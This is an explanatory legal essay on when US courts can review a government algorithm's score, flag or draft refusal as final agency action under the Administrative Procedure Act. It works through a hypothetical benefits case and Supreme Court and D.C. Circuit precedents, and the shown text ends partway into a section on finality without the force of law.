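# When an Algorithm's Recommendation in Government Can Be Reviewed in Court as a Final Decision

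## What courts can review and what government algorithms produce

Government agencies use software to score, sort and match people, and to draft documents for officials to sign. Someone who loses a benefit, visa or license after software has handled their case may want a court to review what the software did. Under United States federal law, courts usually review only an agency's final decision, and agencies often argue that the software's output was only advice and that an official made the decision. Whether that argument succeeds depends on how the agency arranged its process and on the consequences for the person affected.

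### From data to refusal letter

In a hypothetical case, Ruth Keller applies to a federal agency for a monthly income benefit. The agency's database adds wage records from a state labor office to her form. A contractor's software then gives her claim a score of 0.81, meaning an estimated 81 percent chance that she earns too much to qualify. The agency's program office decided last year that any score above 0.70 should carry the label "likely ineligible" and trigger a suggested refusal and a draft letter. A caseworker opens the file, reads the suggestion and clicks "approve." The letter, sent the next morning, says that her income is too high and that she may appeal within 60 days to a separate unit of the agency. If she doesn't appeal, she gets no benefit. If the wage records belong to a different Ruth Keller, the error entered when the database added them to her form, and no one checked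 for it afterward.

This sequence is a decision chain, meaning the steps from the data to the consequence for the person, with the body responsible for each. The labor office is responsible for the wage records, the contractor for the model, the program office for the cut-off, the caseworker for the approval, and the appeals unit for anything after that. The cut-off is easy to overlook because it appears nowhere in Keller's file. But Engstrom, Ho and colleagues (2020) point out in *Government by Algorithm*, a report to a federal advisory body on administrative procedure, that a threshold sets the balance between wrongly flagging people and wrongly missing them. The program office set that balance for every claimant before Keller applied.

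An output is whatever a tool gives to an official or to another system. Keller's case contains a score (0.81), a category ("likely ineligible"), a recommendation (refuse) and a draft (the letter). Other tools produce flags or rankings. A screening tool is software that sorts people or cases for approval, refusal, closer review or investigation. The same kind of output can have very different effects in different decision processes. The Quick Disability Determinations model, which the Social Security Administration (2024) describes in an inventory of its AI, scores new disability claims to find those where approval is highly likely and the medical evidence is easy to get, so that staff can take them first. A low score means a claim does not get this priority, but it does not in itself refuse the claim. Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration and border agents use, compares faces and fingerprints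 with agency records, according to the news site FedScoop. Its output is a match, which an agent in the street may act on within minutes. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, a memo from the head of the government's personnel office (Kupor, 2026), discusses tools that summarize résumés, rank candidates and propose which applicants fail the minimum qualifications.

### How widely federal agencies use these tools

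The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency management, publishes a yearly inventory of federal AI uses. The latest, for 2025, lists 3,611, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Department of Health and Human Services reported the most, 447, followed by NASA with 425 and the Department of Veterans Affairs with 367. Only about half of the total, 1,818, had reached deployment or a pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

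The rate of growth is uncertain. Government Executive puts it at 105 percent, from a 2024 count of 1,757. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69 percent, which implies a 2024 count above 2,100. Some of the rise probably reflects clearer reporting instructions. Brookings researcher Valerie Wirtschafter told FedScoop that better reporting, new uses and NASA probably all contributed.

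Many of these uses, such as chatbots and back-office aids, do not decide anything about anyone. Most of the relevant ones are among the 445 that agencies classed as "high-impact," 12.3 percent of the inventory. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), the OMB memo behind the label, applies it where an output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights, safety or access to services. Under the memo, AI is presumed to be high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for decisions on benefits, for immigration risk assessments or for identifying criminal suspects. Brookings counts 17 uses that support services and benefits at the Social Security Administration, about half of that agency's list, and 86 that support law enforcement at the Department of Homeland Security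 (DHS). DHS classed 35 of its law enforcement uses as high-impact, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

The inventory also omits uses by the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which do not report them, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report common commercial products in bulk. A more important gap for legal purposes is that the OMB memo does not count software that only follows rules written by people as AI. A fixed formula or a database match can lead to the denial of a benefit just as a trained model can, and many of the leading court cases concern formulas, matches and guidance documents (agency statements of policy or interpretation that are not supposed to have the force of law).

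Agencies already argue over what counts as advice when they fill in the inventory. If a tool is labeled high-impact, the agency must, among other duties, test it before deployment, assess its impact and provide human review for people harmed by a decision. Those duties don't apply if the tool is not "a principal basis" for a decision. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found that 32 had lost the sensitive label they carried in 2024, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the tool was not the principal basis for a decision. Some of these changes may reflect new wording, since the 2024 rules also covered tools that "significantly influence" an outcome. FedScoop found that DHS also relied heavily on this reason. Just Security, a law and policy forum, had objected that an earlier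 DHS inventory treated some tools as harmless to rights because a person reviews their output, even though that output may feed an investigation and people tend to defer to machines.

Government guidance partly supports that objection. Vought's memo allows a high-impact finding with or without human oversight. Kupor calls the inquiry "functional, not formal" and asks what actually supplied the justification for the decision. An official supplies it by checking the underlying documents and reasoning from them, rather than approving the output without looking. Keller's caseworker read only the suggestion, so under that approach the score would have been the principal basis of the refusal. But these memos manage risk inside the executive branch, and by its own terms Kupor's creates no right enforceable in court, so a judge would start from a statute.

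### Judicial review and the two-part test

In judicial review, a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether it chose well. A judge in Keller's case would ask whether the agency stayed within its powers, followed the required procedure and gave a reasonable explanation supported by the facts. The judge would not decide whether the country ought to pay her.

The main statute is the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. It sets default procedures for federal agencies and gives people harmed by agency action a general right to sue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025). The Act covers only federal authorities, so a claimant challenging a state welfare office must rely on another law. The Supreme Court has also held that the President is not an "agency" under the Act.

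Under section 704 of the APA, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 5*, courts can review actions that another statute makes reviewable, and any "final agency action" that a person has no other adequate way to challenge in court. When a court reviews a final action, it can also examine preliminary and intermediate steps that a person cannot challenge directly. An available appeal within the agency does not stop a decision from being final unless a statute expressly says it does, or the agency's own rules require the appeal and suspend the decision in the meantime. Keller's letter says that she *may* appeal, and the refusal took effect at once, so she might be able to go straight to court if no statute requires her to appeal first.

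The APA does not define "final," but the Supreme Court has supplied a two-part test, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defining Final Agency Action for APA and CRA Review* (2026) sets out. An action is final if the agency has finished deciding, so that the action is more than a tentative or intermediate step, and if the action determines rights or obligations or has legal consequences. Courts look at substance, so the label on a document does not settle whether the action is final.

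Under this test, Keller's refusal looks final, but her score alone looks like an intermediate step. The same Congressional Research Service paper notes that an agency recommendation will usually fail the test to the extent that it is "merely advisory and preliminary." The argument over government software depends on that qualification. If caseworkers approve every suggested refusal, the advice may be binding in practice, meaning that officials treat it as settling the matter even though it is optional on paper. Even so, a score can be the principal basis for a refusal, which is the OMB question, and still be an intermediate step that a court will examine only together with the refusal.

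### What a claimant can attack

The narrowest challenge Keller's lawyer could bring is to the score itself, the 0.81. A ruling on the score would address the error directly, but this challenge is also the most open to the objection that the score is not yet a final decision. Section 704 allows the lawyer to challenge the refusal instead and have the score reviewed as a step that led to it.

The refusal of benefits is the safest action to challenge because it fits comfortably within the APA's definition of agency action, which includes an order, a sanction, relief and the denial of relief. But a successful challenge may help only Keller, because the agency can correct her wage record, pay her and leave the software and the cut-off unchanged for everyone else.

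A challenge to the agency's general adoption of the tool would have the widest effect but is the hardest to frame. The Supreme Court requires a plaintiff to challenge a particular agency action that causes harm, and does not let plaintiffs seek "wholesale improvement" of a program through a court order. A complaint about "the agency's use of AI" would therefore probably fail. A plaintiff would have a better chance challenging the program office's instruction that every claim above 0.70 receive a suggested refusal, because that instruction is a specific act with a date and an author. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that software may itself qualify as a "rule" under the APA, since it encodes legal principles and agency priorities. If so, people might be able to challenge it before an agency applies it to them.

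Whichever target the lawyer picks, three questions need separate answers: whether a court may hear the case, whether the agency first had to give public notice and invite comment, and whether the agency acted lawfully. Finality is part of the first question, along with other requirements such as standing, for which the plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the agency's action caused and a court can remedy. The APA generally requires notice and comment for legislative rules, which have the force of law. The answer to one question doesn't settle the others. Keller's refusal is a decision about one person, so the agency could make it without consulting the public, and a court could still review it. Some courts have held that a guidance document can likewise be final because of its practical effects, even if it lacks the legal force that triggers notice and comment.

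Establishing finality gets Keller into court, but to win she must show a defect listed in section 706 of the APA, for example that the refusal was arbitrary, exceeded the agency's powers, violated the Constitution or was made without a required procedure. If the program office should have sought public comment on its cut-off and did not, a court can set the cut-off aside on that ground alone. A badly flawed tool can also go unreviewed for years because nobody has found a final action to challenge.

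### Early or late review

Finality largely determines when someone can sue, and the parties want that to happen at different times. Suppose Keller's agency runs 200,000 claims a year through the software, and 2 percent of them, or 4,000 people's claims, are wrongly refused. If the first claimant to sue needs two years to get through the agency's appeal and obtain a ruling, 8,000 people will have been wrongly refused by then, and some of them will never appeal. A challenge to the cut-off on the day the program office adopted it could have spared nearly all of them. A later victory would not make up for all the harm, because the APA does not authorize money damages.

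Agencies and courts have reasons to wait. An appeals officer may spot the wrong wage record and pay Keller, which would end the dispute without a judge. Under the doctrine of ripeness, courts decline disputes that are still abstract; they ask whether the issues are ready for decision and whether delay would cause hardship. Software complicates the timing because it can change. Engstrom and colleagues describe a model at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, that changes as it learns from past referrals to enforcement staff. The version a court examines early may differ from the one the agency ends up using, which favors waiting. But by the time a late case arrives, an update may have removed the faulty prediction, and the person it harmed then has to prove what an earlier version did.

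Delay also has risks for the agency. The default deadline for suing the federal government is six years, though Congress has set other deadlines for some programs. In *Corner Post*, the Supreme Court held that the six-year period starts when the agency's action injures the plaintiff, even if the agency finalized that action long before. Under this default, if a scoring rule first harms a claimant in the rule's tenth year, the claimant may still be in time to challenge the rule itself, as long as the rule was final agency action.

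## Has the agency finished deciding?

The first half of the finality test from *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) requires an action to mark the "consummation" of the agency's decision-making. Applying this to a process that includes software starts with listing every step in the decision chain, including the automatic ones. The questions for the challenged step are then who can still change the result, whether that person normally reconsiders it, and whether the affected person can do anything more inside the agency.

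In Ruth Keller's case, the software's score of 0.81 does not look final, because the caseworker can still approve her claim and nothing happens to her until the caseworker acts. The refusal letter does look final, even though the appeals unit can reverse the decision, because the unit acts only if Keller asks and she goes without the benefit in the meantime. But her caseworker never reconsidered anything, and judges disagree about whether a power to change the result should still count if officials rarely use it. The four leading cases on the point involve a census report, a list of military bases, a wetlands order and a staff letter, and none concerns software.

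### Reports that a President could change

After the 1990 census, Massachusetts lost a seat in the House of Representatives to Washington State. The Census Bureau had assigned 922,819 military personnel serving overseas to the home states listed in their personnel files, which was enough to move the seat, and Massachusetts sued. According to the opinion in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), reproduced on FindLaw, the Secretary of Commerce reported the population totals to the President, who calculated each state's seats using a formula set by Congress and sent the result to Congress.

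Massachusetts argued that the President only did arithmetic, so the Secretary made the real decision. The Supreme Court agreed that the calculation was mechanical but held that the Secretary's report was not final, calling it "more like a tentative recommendation than a final and binding determination." No law stopped the President from telling the Secretary to revise the count, and the Commerce Department had announced that it might still correct the numbers. Until the President reported to Congress, no state had a right to any particular number of seats.

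The President had less discretion in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a Supreme Court case about the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard. Under a 1990 law, the Secretary of Defense proposed bases to close, and an independent commission held hearings and sent its own list to the President, who had two weeks to accept or reject the whole list. If he accepted it, the Secretary had to close the bases unless Congress blocked the plan within 45 days. The plaintiffs alleged that the commission had used improper criteria and held closed meetings with the Navy. They argued that its list was the final decision because the President could not change any entry. The Court called this limit "immaterial," since no base would close without the President's approval and he could refuse it for any reason. Only five justices joined this part of the opinion, according to the Court's syllabus.

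An agency defending its software would rely heavily on these two cases. A caseworker who can only click "approve" or "reject" has the same choice as the President in *Dalton*, and one who always clicks "approve" resembles the President in *Franklin*, who applied a set formula to the census figures. The Court relied on what the law allowed the President to do, not on how often presidents had sent a report back. But the President is an unusual official. In *Franklin* the Court found it hard to see why Congress would involve him at all without leaving him his usual power over subordinates. A claimant can reply that no one would presume that a junior caseworker told to follow the score has such power.

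The plaintiffs in *Dalton* were also worse off than Keller would be. They could not use the APA to challenge the commission's list, and they could not use it to challenge the President's approval because he is not an "agency." The Court would not review his approval by another route either, because the 1990 law left the choice to him. Keller's caseworker works for an agency, so a ruling that Keller's score is not final only postpones review until the refusal.

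### An order that the agency might reconsider

Michael and Chantell Sackett filled part of their lot in Idaho with dirt and rock to build a house. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered them to restore the land, saying it contained protected wetlands. They asked for a hearing, and EPA refused. In *Sackett v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2012), the government argued before the Supreme Court that the order was only a step in EPA's deliberations, partly because EPA had invited the couple in the order to discuss its terms informally and point out mistakes.

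The justices unanimously disagreed. The invitation gave the Sacketts no right to further review, and the "mere possibility that an agency might reconsider" did not keep the order from being final. EPA had already decided that the couple had broken the law. It still had to decide whether to sue them, but the Court treated that as a separate matter.

One way to reconcile *Sackett* with the two earlier cases is to ask what would have happened if no one had taken further action. Without the President's action, no state would have gained a seat and no base would have closed, whereas EPA's order would have stayed in force. By that test, inviting the reader to call with corrections does not make a refusal letter less final.

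### The staff letter in *Soundboard*

Soundboard software lets telemarketing agents play recorded clips during a call instead of speaking. In 2009, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection regulator, told one company in a letter that the FTC's restrictions on robocalls did not cover such calls. Consumers complained, and staff learned that some agents were using the software to hold several conversations at once. In November 2016, staff issued a second letter that reversed this conclusion and revoked the first letter, effective May 12, 2017. A trade association sued and lost, 2 to 1, in *Soundboard Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Like EPA's order, the second letter would take effect without any further step, but it was written by a staff member rather than the head of the agency.

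Judge Wilkins, who wrote for the majority, considered that difference central. An associate director had signed the letter, which repeatedly described its advice as the view of staff and did not bind the Commission. The FTC's regulations supported the distinction. When the Commission itself gives advice, it must give notice before withdrawing it, and it may not proceed against someone who disclosed all the facts and relied on the advice in good faith. Staff advice carries neither protection. The Commission could also still decide the question itself. The association could ask it for an opinion, and the commissioners would have to vote before issuing any complaint, which would require them to decide for the first time whether staff had read the rule correctly.

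The majority refused to count the letter's effect on the industry at this stage, because consequences belong to the second half of the test. Otherwise, Wilkins wrote, even a paralegal's personal opinion might become final if its consequences were serious enough. He also expected that if companies could take staff advice straight to court, staff would give less of it and judges would have to rule on undeveloped facts.

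In dissent, Judge Millett looked at how the FTC actually handled requests for advice. They all went to the Commission's secretary, and staff answered those that did not warrant an opinion from the Commission. She reasoned that the Commission had already declined to decide this one by leaving it to staff. Staff had written 57 of the 59 advisory opinions on the FTC's website, and neither of the other two purported to review a staff opinion. Millett thought it would be futile for the association to ask again, because the regulations provided no appeal from staff to the Commission and the FTC's lawyer conceded that the Commission would not have to answer.

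She did not accept that the Commission's power to withdraw the letter made it tentative. The Commission had reserved the same power over its own opinions, which she considered plainly final, and it would not need to "rescind" a mere suggestion. Staff had also expressed no doubt, and they relied on the rule's "plain meaning," gave the industry six months to comply, and set the effective date themselves. The disclaimer at the end was boilerplate, repeated almost word for word in every staff opinion on the website. Under section 704, an action can be final even when an appeal is available, and no appeal was available here.

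Millett also gave weight to the letter's consequences. Companies expected to lay off workers or close. The FTC could seek penalties of roughly $40,000 per violation from a company that knew it was breaking the rule, and the FTC's lawyer agreed that the letter would be a factor in proving knowledge. The threat of penalties might also deter lawful speech. She wrote that if agencies want to give advice, they should word it as advice, allow internal review or attach no substantial consequences to ignoring it.

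The Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Mauro and Coyle, 2019, *Justices Won't Be Sounding Board on 'Final Agency Action'*). The majority's approach therefore stands in the D.C. Circuit, but other courts may weigh the same facts differently. The Third Circuit adds five "pragmatic considerations" to the two-part test, including the immediate effect on the challenger's daily operations (Sheffner, 2018, *D.C. Circuit Rules FTC Opinion Letter Not "Final Agency Action"*).

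The majority's reasoning helps an agency whose regulations have a person make the decision, with the software's output as something for that person to consider. It does not support calling a signed refusal tentative just because the caseworker is junior. The D.C. Circuit observed that the FTC delegates power expressly when it wants staff to act for it, and a benefits caseworker will often hold that kind of authority. The majority also cited an earlier ruling that courts consider how an agency later treats the action, so a claimant could rely on evidence that officials treat scores as settled.

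Millett's worry about evasion has some merit. The Volokh Conspiracy's *When Is Agency Action Final for Purposes of Judicial Review?*, a legal blog post on the case, argues that agencies have "every incentive" to pressure companies through actions that courts cannot review, though it also calls review of every staff letter unworkable. After *Sackett*, the Congressional Research Service said that EPA might turn to nonbinding letters for the same reason. An agency could also add a nominal approval step after an algorithm's score, and under the majority's approach a challenger would have to show that nothing was left to decide at that step.

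### Four outputs compared

**A draft refusal awaiting signature** is not final, because the official can still decline to sign it and the claimant loses nothing until it is signed. This probably holds even if the official has signed every earlier draft, because *Franklin* and *Dalton* depended on the power to refuse. Once the official signs and the agency sends the letter, the possibility of reopening the case no longer matters much. If a system signs and sends the letter without anyone's approval, the decision is complete when the letter goes out.

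**A score sent to another agency** requires a separate look at each agency. Suppose Keller's agency sends her 0.81 to a federal housing office that decides rent subsidies. If the housing office weighs the score along with her pay slips, its own decision is the one to challenge. But the score itself may be the decision to challenge if the housing office's rules require it to refuse anyone above 0.70 and only the first agency can correct the score, because the first agency has then finished its work and the second has nothing left to decide. *Sackett* offers some support, because EPA's order also made it much harder for the couple to get a permit from another agency, the Army Corps of Engineers. The Supreme Court held that the chance to apply for that permit and sue over a denial was not an adequate remedy for EPA's order. In *Soundboard*, the D.C. Circuit distinguished an earlier case in which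 EPA guidance was final partly because it bound state permitting authorities.

**A flag that triggers an automatic status change** has the strongest claim to be final, because no one decides anything between the flag and the result. The syllabus in vLex's *Franklin v. Massachusetts* contrasts the census report with agency actions that automatically set off a course of action whatever the President chooses to do. If a database match changes a person's record from "eligible" to "ineligible" overnight, the person's safest approach is to challenge the changed status and cite the match as the step that produced it. The agency may reply that staff can restore the record on request, but *Sackett* largely rebuts that argument. The agency has a better argument if the flag only pauses a case and an official must then decide whether to end eligibility.

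**When a recommendation takes effect unless someone objects**, its finality depends on what an objection does. Suppose software recommends on March 1 that a benefit should end, and a supervisor has until March 11 to object. If an objection would cancel the recommendation, a lawsuit on March 5 is too early. If the deadline passes without an objection, the benefit stops on March 11 and the agency has made its decision, even if no one opened the file. The Congressional Research Service describes a close parallel in rulemaking. One court held that a "direct final rule" was not final until the comment period ended, because the agency had to withdraw the rule if it received any adverse comment. By contrast, courts have treated an "interim final rule" as final even while the agency invites comments and might amend it. Those rulings concern rules for the public, not decisions about individuals, but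 the same distinction applies. If the benefit had stopped on March 1 and the supervisor could only restore it, the action would probably have been final that day.

### When a challenge comes too early

A court that finds no final action dismisses the APA claim without deciding whether the agency acted lawfully. The claimant can sue again after the final decision but has lost time and legal fees. In *Soundboard*, the trial judge found the letter final and ruled for the FTC on the substance, but the D.C. Circuit threw out both the judgment and the lawsuit. The association's free speech arguments failed too, because its lawyers had brought them only under the APA. In *Franklin*, the justices considered constitutional claims even after finding nothing to review under the APA. A claimant with a constitutional objection to a tool should therefore plead it separately from the APA claim.

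Most people who sue too early over a score can wait for the refusal and have a court review both under section 704. Keller could then challenge the mistaken wage match, the score and the caseworker's reliance on it in one case, and the agency could no longer keep the score out of court by calling it preliminary. Under section 706 of the U.S. Code, a judge can set aside an agency's "findings, and conclusions" as well as the action itself, which would include a finding about her income based on the wrong records. But the judge must also consider whether the error did any harm. If the caseworker had separately checked Keller's own pay slips and they showed too much income, the bad match might not be enough to overturn the refusal.

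Late review cannot restore the time a person lost because of a wrong output. Section 705 lets a court postpone an agency action or preserve a person's existing rights while it hears the case, if necessary to prevent irreparable injury. That could keep a current benefit running, but it is less useful to a new applicant like Keller, who has no payments to preserve. Section 705 also does nothing about the months before the final decision.

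Section 704 helps flagged applicants least when they eventually win. Suppose a tool wrongly marks an application for closer review, the applicant spends eight months supplying documents and borrowing money for rent, and the agency then approves the claim. Because the agency approved the claim, the applicant has no adverse final decision through which a court could examine the flag. While the claim is still pending, the applicant can ask a court under section 706 to compel action that the agency has "unreasonably delayed." Such an order can make the agency decide, but it does not compensate the applicant for the wait.

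## Does the recommendation carry consequences?

An agency can finish deciding something without changing anyone's legal position. Under the second half of the finality test, the action must also determine rights or obligations, or have legal consequences. The refusal Ruth Keller received clearly meets this requirement. Her score of 0.81 is harder to classify, because a caseworker acted on it and another agency might too. The case that gave the test its present wording also concerned advice to a body that would make the decision itself, and the Supreme Court held that the advice was final.

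### Two endangered fish and an irrigation project

The Bureau of Reclamation runs the Klamath Project, a network of lakes, dams and irrigation canals in northern California and southern Oregon. In 1992 it notified the Fish and Wildlife Service that the project might affect two endangered fish, the Lost River sucker and the shortnose sucker. The Endangered Species Act required the Bureau to consult the Service and required the Service to reply with a written "biological opinion." The Service concluded that the project was likely to jeopardize both species. It proposed minimum water levels in two reservoirs as an alternative, and the Bureau said it would comply.

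Two irrigation districts and the operators of two ranches expected to get less water. They sued the Service but not the Bureau, arguing that no available evidence showed that the fish were declining or that the water levels would help the fish. The government replied that the Service had only given advice. The Bureau still had to decide how to run the project, and it had no legal duty to accept the proposal.

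In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument at two points. The first was standing, specifically whether the plaintiffs could trace their injury to the Service. Justice Scalia wrote that a defendant need not have taken the last step before the injury, as long as its action had a "determinative or coercive effect" on whoever did. Although the biological opinion was advisory in theory, it was coercive in practice because an agency that departed from it had to put its reasons on record, which ordinarily required expertise about species that the agency lacked. The government conceded that agencies very rarely went ahead with actions the Service thought likely to jeopardize a species.

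The Court addressed finality in only a paragraph. Everyone agreed that the Service had finished deciding. The legal consequences came from the opinion and the attached "incidental take statement." Anyone who knowingly "took" an endangered animal, which includes harming it, risked a civil fine of as much as $25,000 for each violation. A criminal conviction could bring a year in prison and a $50,000 fine. The statement set conditions under which the Bureau could harm some of the fish without breaking the law. The two documents therefore "alter the legal regime" for the Bureau, which had permission only if it met the conditions. The census report in *Franklin* and the list of bases in *Dalton* had no such effect on the President, who could disregard either one without legal risk.

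These consequences fell on the Bureau, not on the ranchers who sued. A claimant like Keller may therefore be able to rely on a score's effect on the official who receives it, even if she never sees it. But *Bennett*'s well-known remarks about coercion, and the concession that agencies almost always complied, help her less than they seem to, because they come from the discussion of standing, which the Court warned against confusing with finality. If caseworkers accepted 98 percent of suggested refusals, that agreement rate (the share of cases in which the official's decision matches the tool's recommendation) would be good evidence that the score caused Keller's loss, but the Court did not hold that such a rate would make the score final.

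The distinction from the earlier cases is also weaker than the Court suggested. In their working paper *Pursuing Pragmatic Finality in Agency Action*, Hickman and Thomson (2017) point out that the biological opinion affected the irrigators only by authorizing something that another agency might do. They argue that, by the same reasoning, the census report and the base list might also have been final, because each triggered a presidential power that could eventually affect the plaintiffs.

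### When a score works like a biological opinion

Suppose again that Keller's agency sends her 0.81 to a federal housing office that decides rent subsidies. Under *Bennett*, a court would look at what the housing official risks by disregarding it.

If the official can depart from the score without explanation or penalty, the score resembles the census report. If a regulation requires written reasons for approving anyone above 0.70, the official faces one of the pressures the Bureau faced. That duty alone is probably not enough, because the Court's finality ruling rested on the permission to harm the fish. The closest match to that permission would be a rule that protects officials from liability for subsidies paid in error only if they followed the score. Keller could then argue that the first agency had changed the official's legal position before the official opened her file.

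She might not have to wait for the housing office to act. In *Dow AgroSciences v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2011), insecticide manufacturers challenged a biological opinion on their products, which the Fisheries Service had sent to EPA. The trial court dismissed the suit because EPA had not yet acted on the opinion and an appeals court could review it along with EPA's eventual order. The Fourth Circuit disagreed, holding that the opinion was already final under *Bennett* and that waiting for EPA would not give the manufacturers an adequate remedy. This ruling helps her only if the score has the legal effect of a biological opinion, and an ordinary risk score doesn't gain that effect by being sent to another agency.

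### The peat miners' lost protection

Three Minnesota companies wanted to mine peat on a 530-acre tract that included wetlands. The Clean Water Act prohibits discharging material into "waters of the United States" without a permit, and it is often hard to tell whether a wetland counts. The Army Corps of Engineers can issue a landowner a "preliminary" determination that the property *may* contain protected waters, or an "approved" determination that states definitively whether it does. The companies received an approved determination that their wetlands were connected to a river about 120 miles away, and sued.

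In the U.S. Supreme Court's *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes Co.* (2016), Chief Justice Roberts first considered what happens when the Corps finds no protected waters on a landowner's property. That determination binds the Corps for five years and, under an agreement between the agencies, binds EPA as well. Because these are the two agencies that can bring civil enforcement cases under the Act, the landowner has a safe harbor from government lawsuits during that period. Private groups can still sue, but not for penalties over violations that have ended. Roberts reasoned that since a favorable determination has these legal consequences, an unfavorable one has legal consequences too, because it denies the landowner the same protection. He pointed to the APA's definition of agency action, which includes denials of relief.

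The justices voted 8 to 0, according to SCOTUSblog, but disagreed about why the determination had consequences. The government argued that the agreement did not cover ordinary determinations and that EPA could revoke it at will. Justice Kagan considered the agreement central because it created the safe harbor. Justice Ginsburg would not rely on it, because she thought it was enough that the determination was definitive and had "an immediate and practical impact." The Regulatory Review's *Finality and the Virtues of Jurisdictional Declarations* likewise suggests that the Court may not have needed the agreement, because the Corps' own regulations call an approved determination final agency action. In a footnote, the majority left open whether an action could be final if the agency had finished deciding but the decision had no legal consequences.

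A screening tool could create the same kind of protection. If Keller's agency published a binding promise not to reopen, for two years, the claims of anyone who scores below 0.30, a score of 0.81 would deny her that promise, and *Hawkes* would support treating the denial as a legal consequence. If the agency just reopened low-scoring claims less often, there would be no promise for her score to deny her. The Corps' two kinds of determination also suggest how much the form of an output can matter. The label "likely ineligible" resembles the preliminary kind, while a database entry that other offices must accept for a fixed period is closer to the approved kind.

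An agreement between agencies about sharing scores could therefore be important evidence if it commits the receiving agency to accept them, though it might not be conclusive. Justice Kennedy, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, left open the view that such an agreement ordinarily cannot make an action final.

### Whether anyone may lawfully ignore it

Lower courts have applied these rulings to documents that create strong pressure to comply but come with no permit or safe harbor. Judges who take a formal view ask whether anyone may lawfully ignore the document. The leading example of this approach is the D.C. Circuit's *National Mining Association v. McCarthy* (2014), a case about coal mining in Appalachia.

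Mining can make streams saltier, which raises their ability to conduct electricity and endangers aquatic life. In a 2011 document called "Final Guidance," EPA recommended that conductivity in the region not exceed 300 to 500 microsiemens per centimeter. States issued the relevant permits, but EPA could object to them. Two states and a group of mining companies argued that the recommended limit was compulsory in practice because EPA would block any permit that exceeded it.

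Then-Judge Kavanaugh wrote that the guidance was legally "meaningless." EPA could not enforce it against a mine or use it to defend denying a permit. Its lawyer conceded in court that states were "free to ignore it." Disclaimers appeared throughout the document, and the thin record did not show that EPA treated the limit as binding. Companies might feel pressure to comply because "the writing is on the wall," but no one had ordered them to do anything.

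The best argument for this approach is that it delays review without preventing it. A company that is denied a permit can sue, and EPA must then defend its policy as if it had never issued the guidance. In Keller's case, if the agency calls the 0.70 cut-off guidance, it should not be able to defend refusing her by pointing out that her score of 0.81 is higher. It would need evidence about her income and some reason to think that a high score means she earns too much. The formal view also gives officials a rule they can apply in advance. Kavanaugh complained that the existing categories were confused, and thought that everyone affected by a document should be able to tell at once what kind it was.

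The weakness of this argument is that the later case may never arise. A mining company that redesigns its project to meet the recommended limit gets its permit and has no denial to challenge. Someone who withdraws a benefit claim after learning that the system has marked it "likely ineligible" also has no denial to challenge. The formal reply is that the pressure to redesign comes from EPA's power to object, which Congress granted and would exist without any guidance.

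### Whether officials treat it as settled

Fourteen years earlier, the same court had looked more closely at how agency guidance worked in practice. States issue operating permits to factories and power plants under the Clean Air Act, but they may not issue a permit if EPA objects within 45 days. In 1998, two senior EPA officials signed a guidance document on how plants should monitor their emissions. EPA said in it, among other things, that a single initial test was not enough, even where an existing emission standard required only one. Power companies sued, and EPA answered that the guidance did not bind anyone.

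In the D.C. Circuit's *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000), Judge Randolph wrote that a document without the force of law can still be "for all practical purposes 'binding.'" This happens when headquarters treats it as controlling in the field, or when the agency bases enforcement on it or leads states and companies to believe that permits will be invalid unless they comply. EPA admitted that its position on the disputed question was settled, and its field officials had to apply it. The law firm Honigman quotes the court's conclusion that EPA had given the states their "marching orders."

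Randolph distinguished "binding" from "final", noting that a judge's temporary restraining order binds people without finally deciding the case. But he was suspicious of EPA's reason for calling the document guidance. An agency can write a broad regulation, then keep adding requirements through circulars and memos posted online, making law without public comment. It may also hope to avoid review by the courts.

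The two rulings differ less than the labels "formal" and "practical" suggest. In *National Mining*, the D.C. Circuit distinguished the *Appalachian Power* guidance because it read as a series of commands with a disclaimer only in the last paragraph. The court also accepted that later conduct counts, and would have considered proof that EPA had applied the conductivity limit as if it were binding. The main difference is that *National Mining* gives the most weight to legal effect, while *Appalachian Power* lets a claimant rely heavily on evidence of how officials behave. Under either decision, an instruction that caseworkers *must* refuse claims above 0.70 is much more likely to be reviewable than a score that appears on their screens with no instruction.

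The Fifth Circuit went further in *Texas v. EEOC* (2019). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, had issued guidance about employers that reject applicants with criminal records. Texas, which bars people with felony convictions from some public jobs, sued. Congress had not given the EEOC power to make binding rules on the subject, so the guidance could not formally oblige Texas to do anything. The court still found the guidance final because it bound EEOC staff when they assessed employers and gave safe harbors to employers that followed it.

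This reasoning applies especially well to software, because a program office that builds a cut-off into a system instructs staff rather than the public, and the Fifth Circuit treated a limit on staff discretion as a legal consequence. The agency's best answer is that its caseworkers remain free to approve a claim whatever the score. If that is true in practice as well as on paper, the Texas ruling does little to help Keller.

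Courts have found other agency statements not to be final. The EEOC once told AT&T in a letter that the company had unlawfully discriminated against an employee. As Hickman and Thomson recount, a court held that the letter was not final because the EEOC had no obligation to sue and its opinion would matter only if it persuaded a judge. Unlike the guidance in the Texas case, the letter did not limit what the EEOC's staff could do.

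### Finality without the force of law

In *National Mining*, the court treated the dispute over finality as a choice between calling the guidance a legislative rule, which courts can review, and calling it a statement of policy, which they can't review yet. The parties had framed the case that way, but this approach encouraged the idea that a document must have the force of law before anyone can challenge it.

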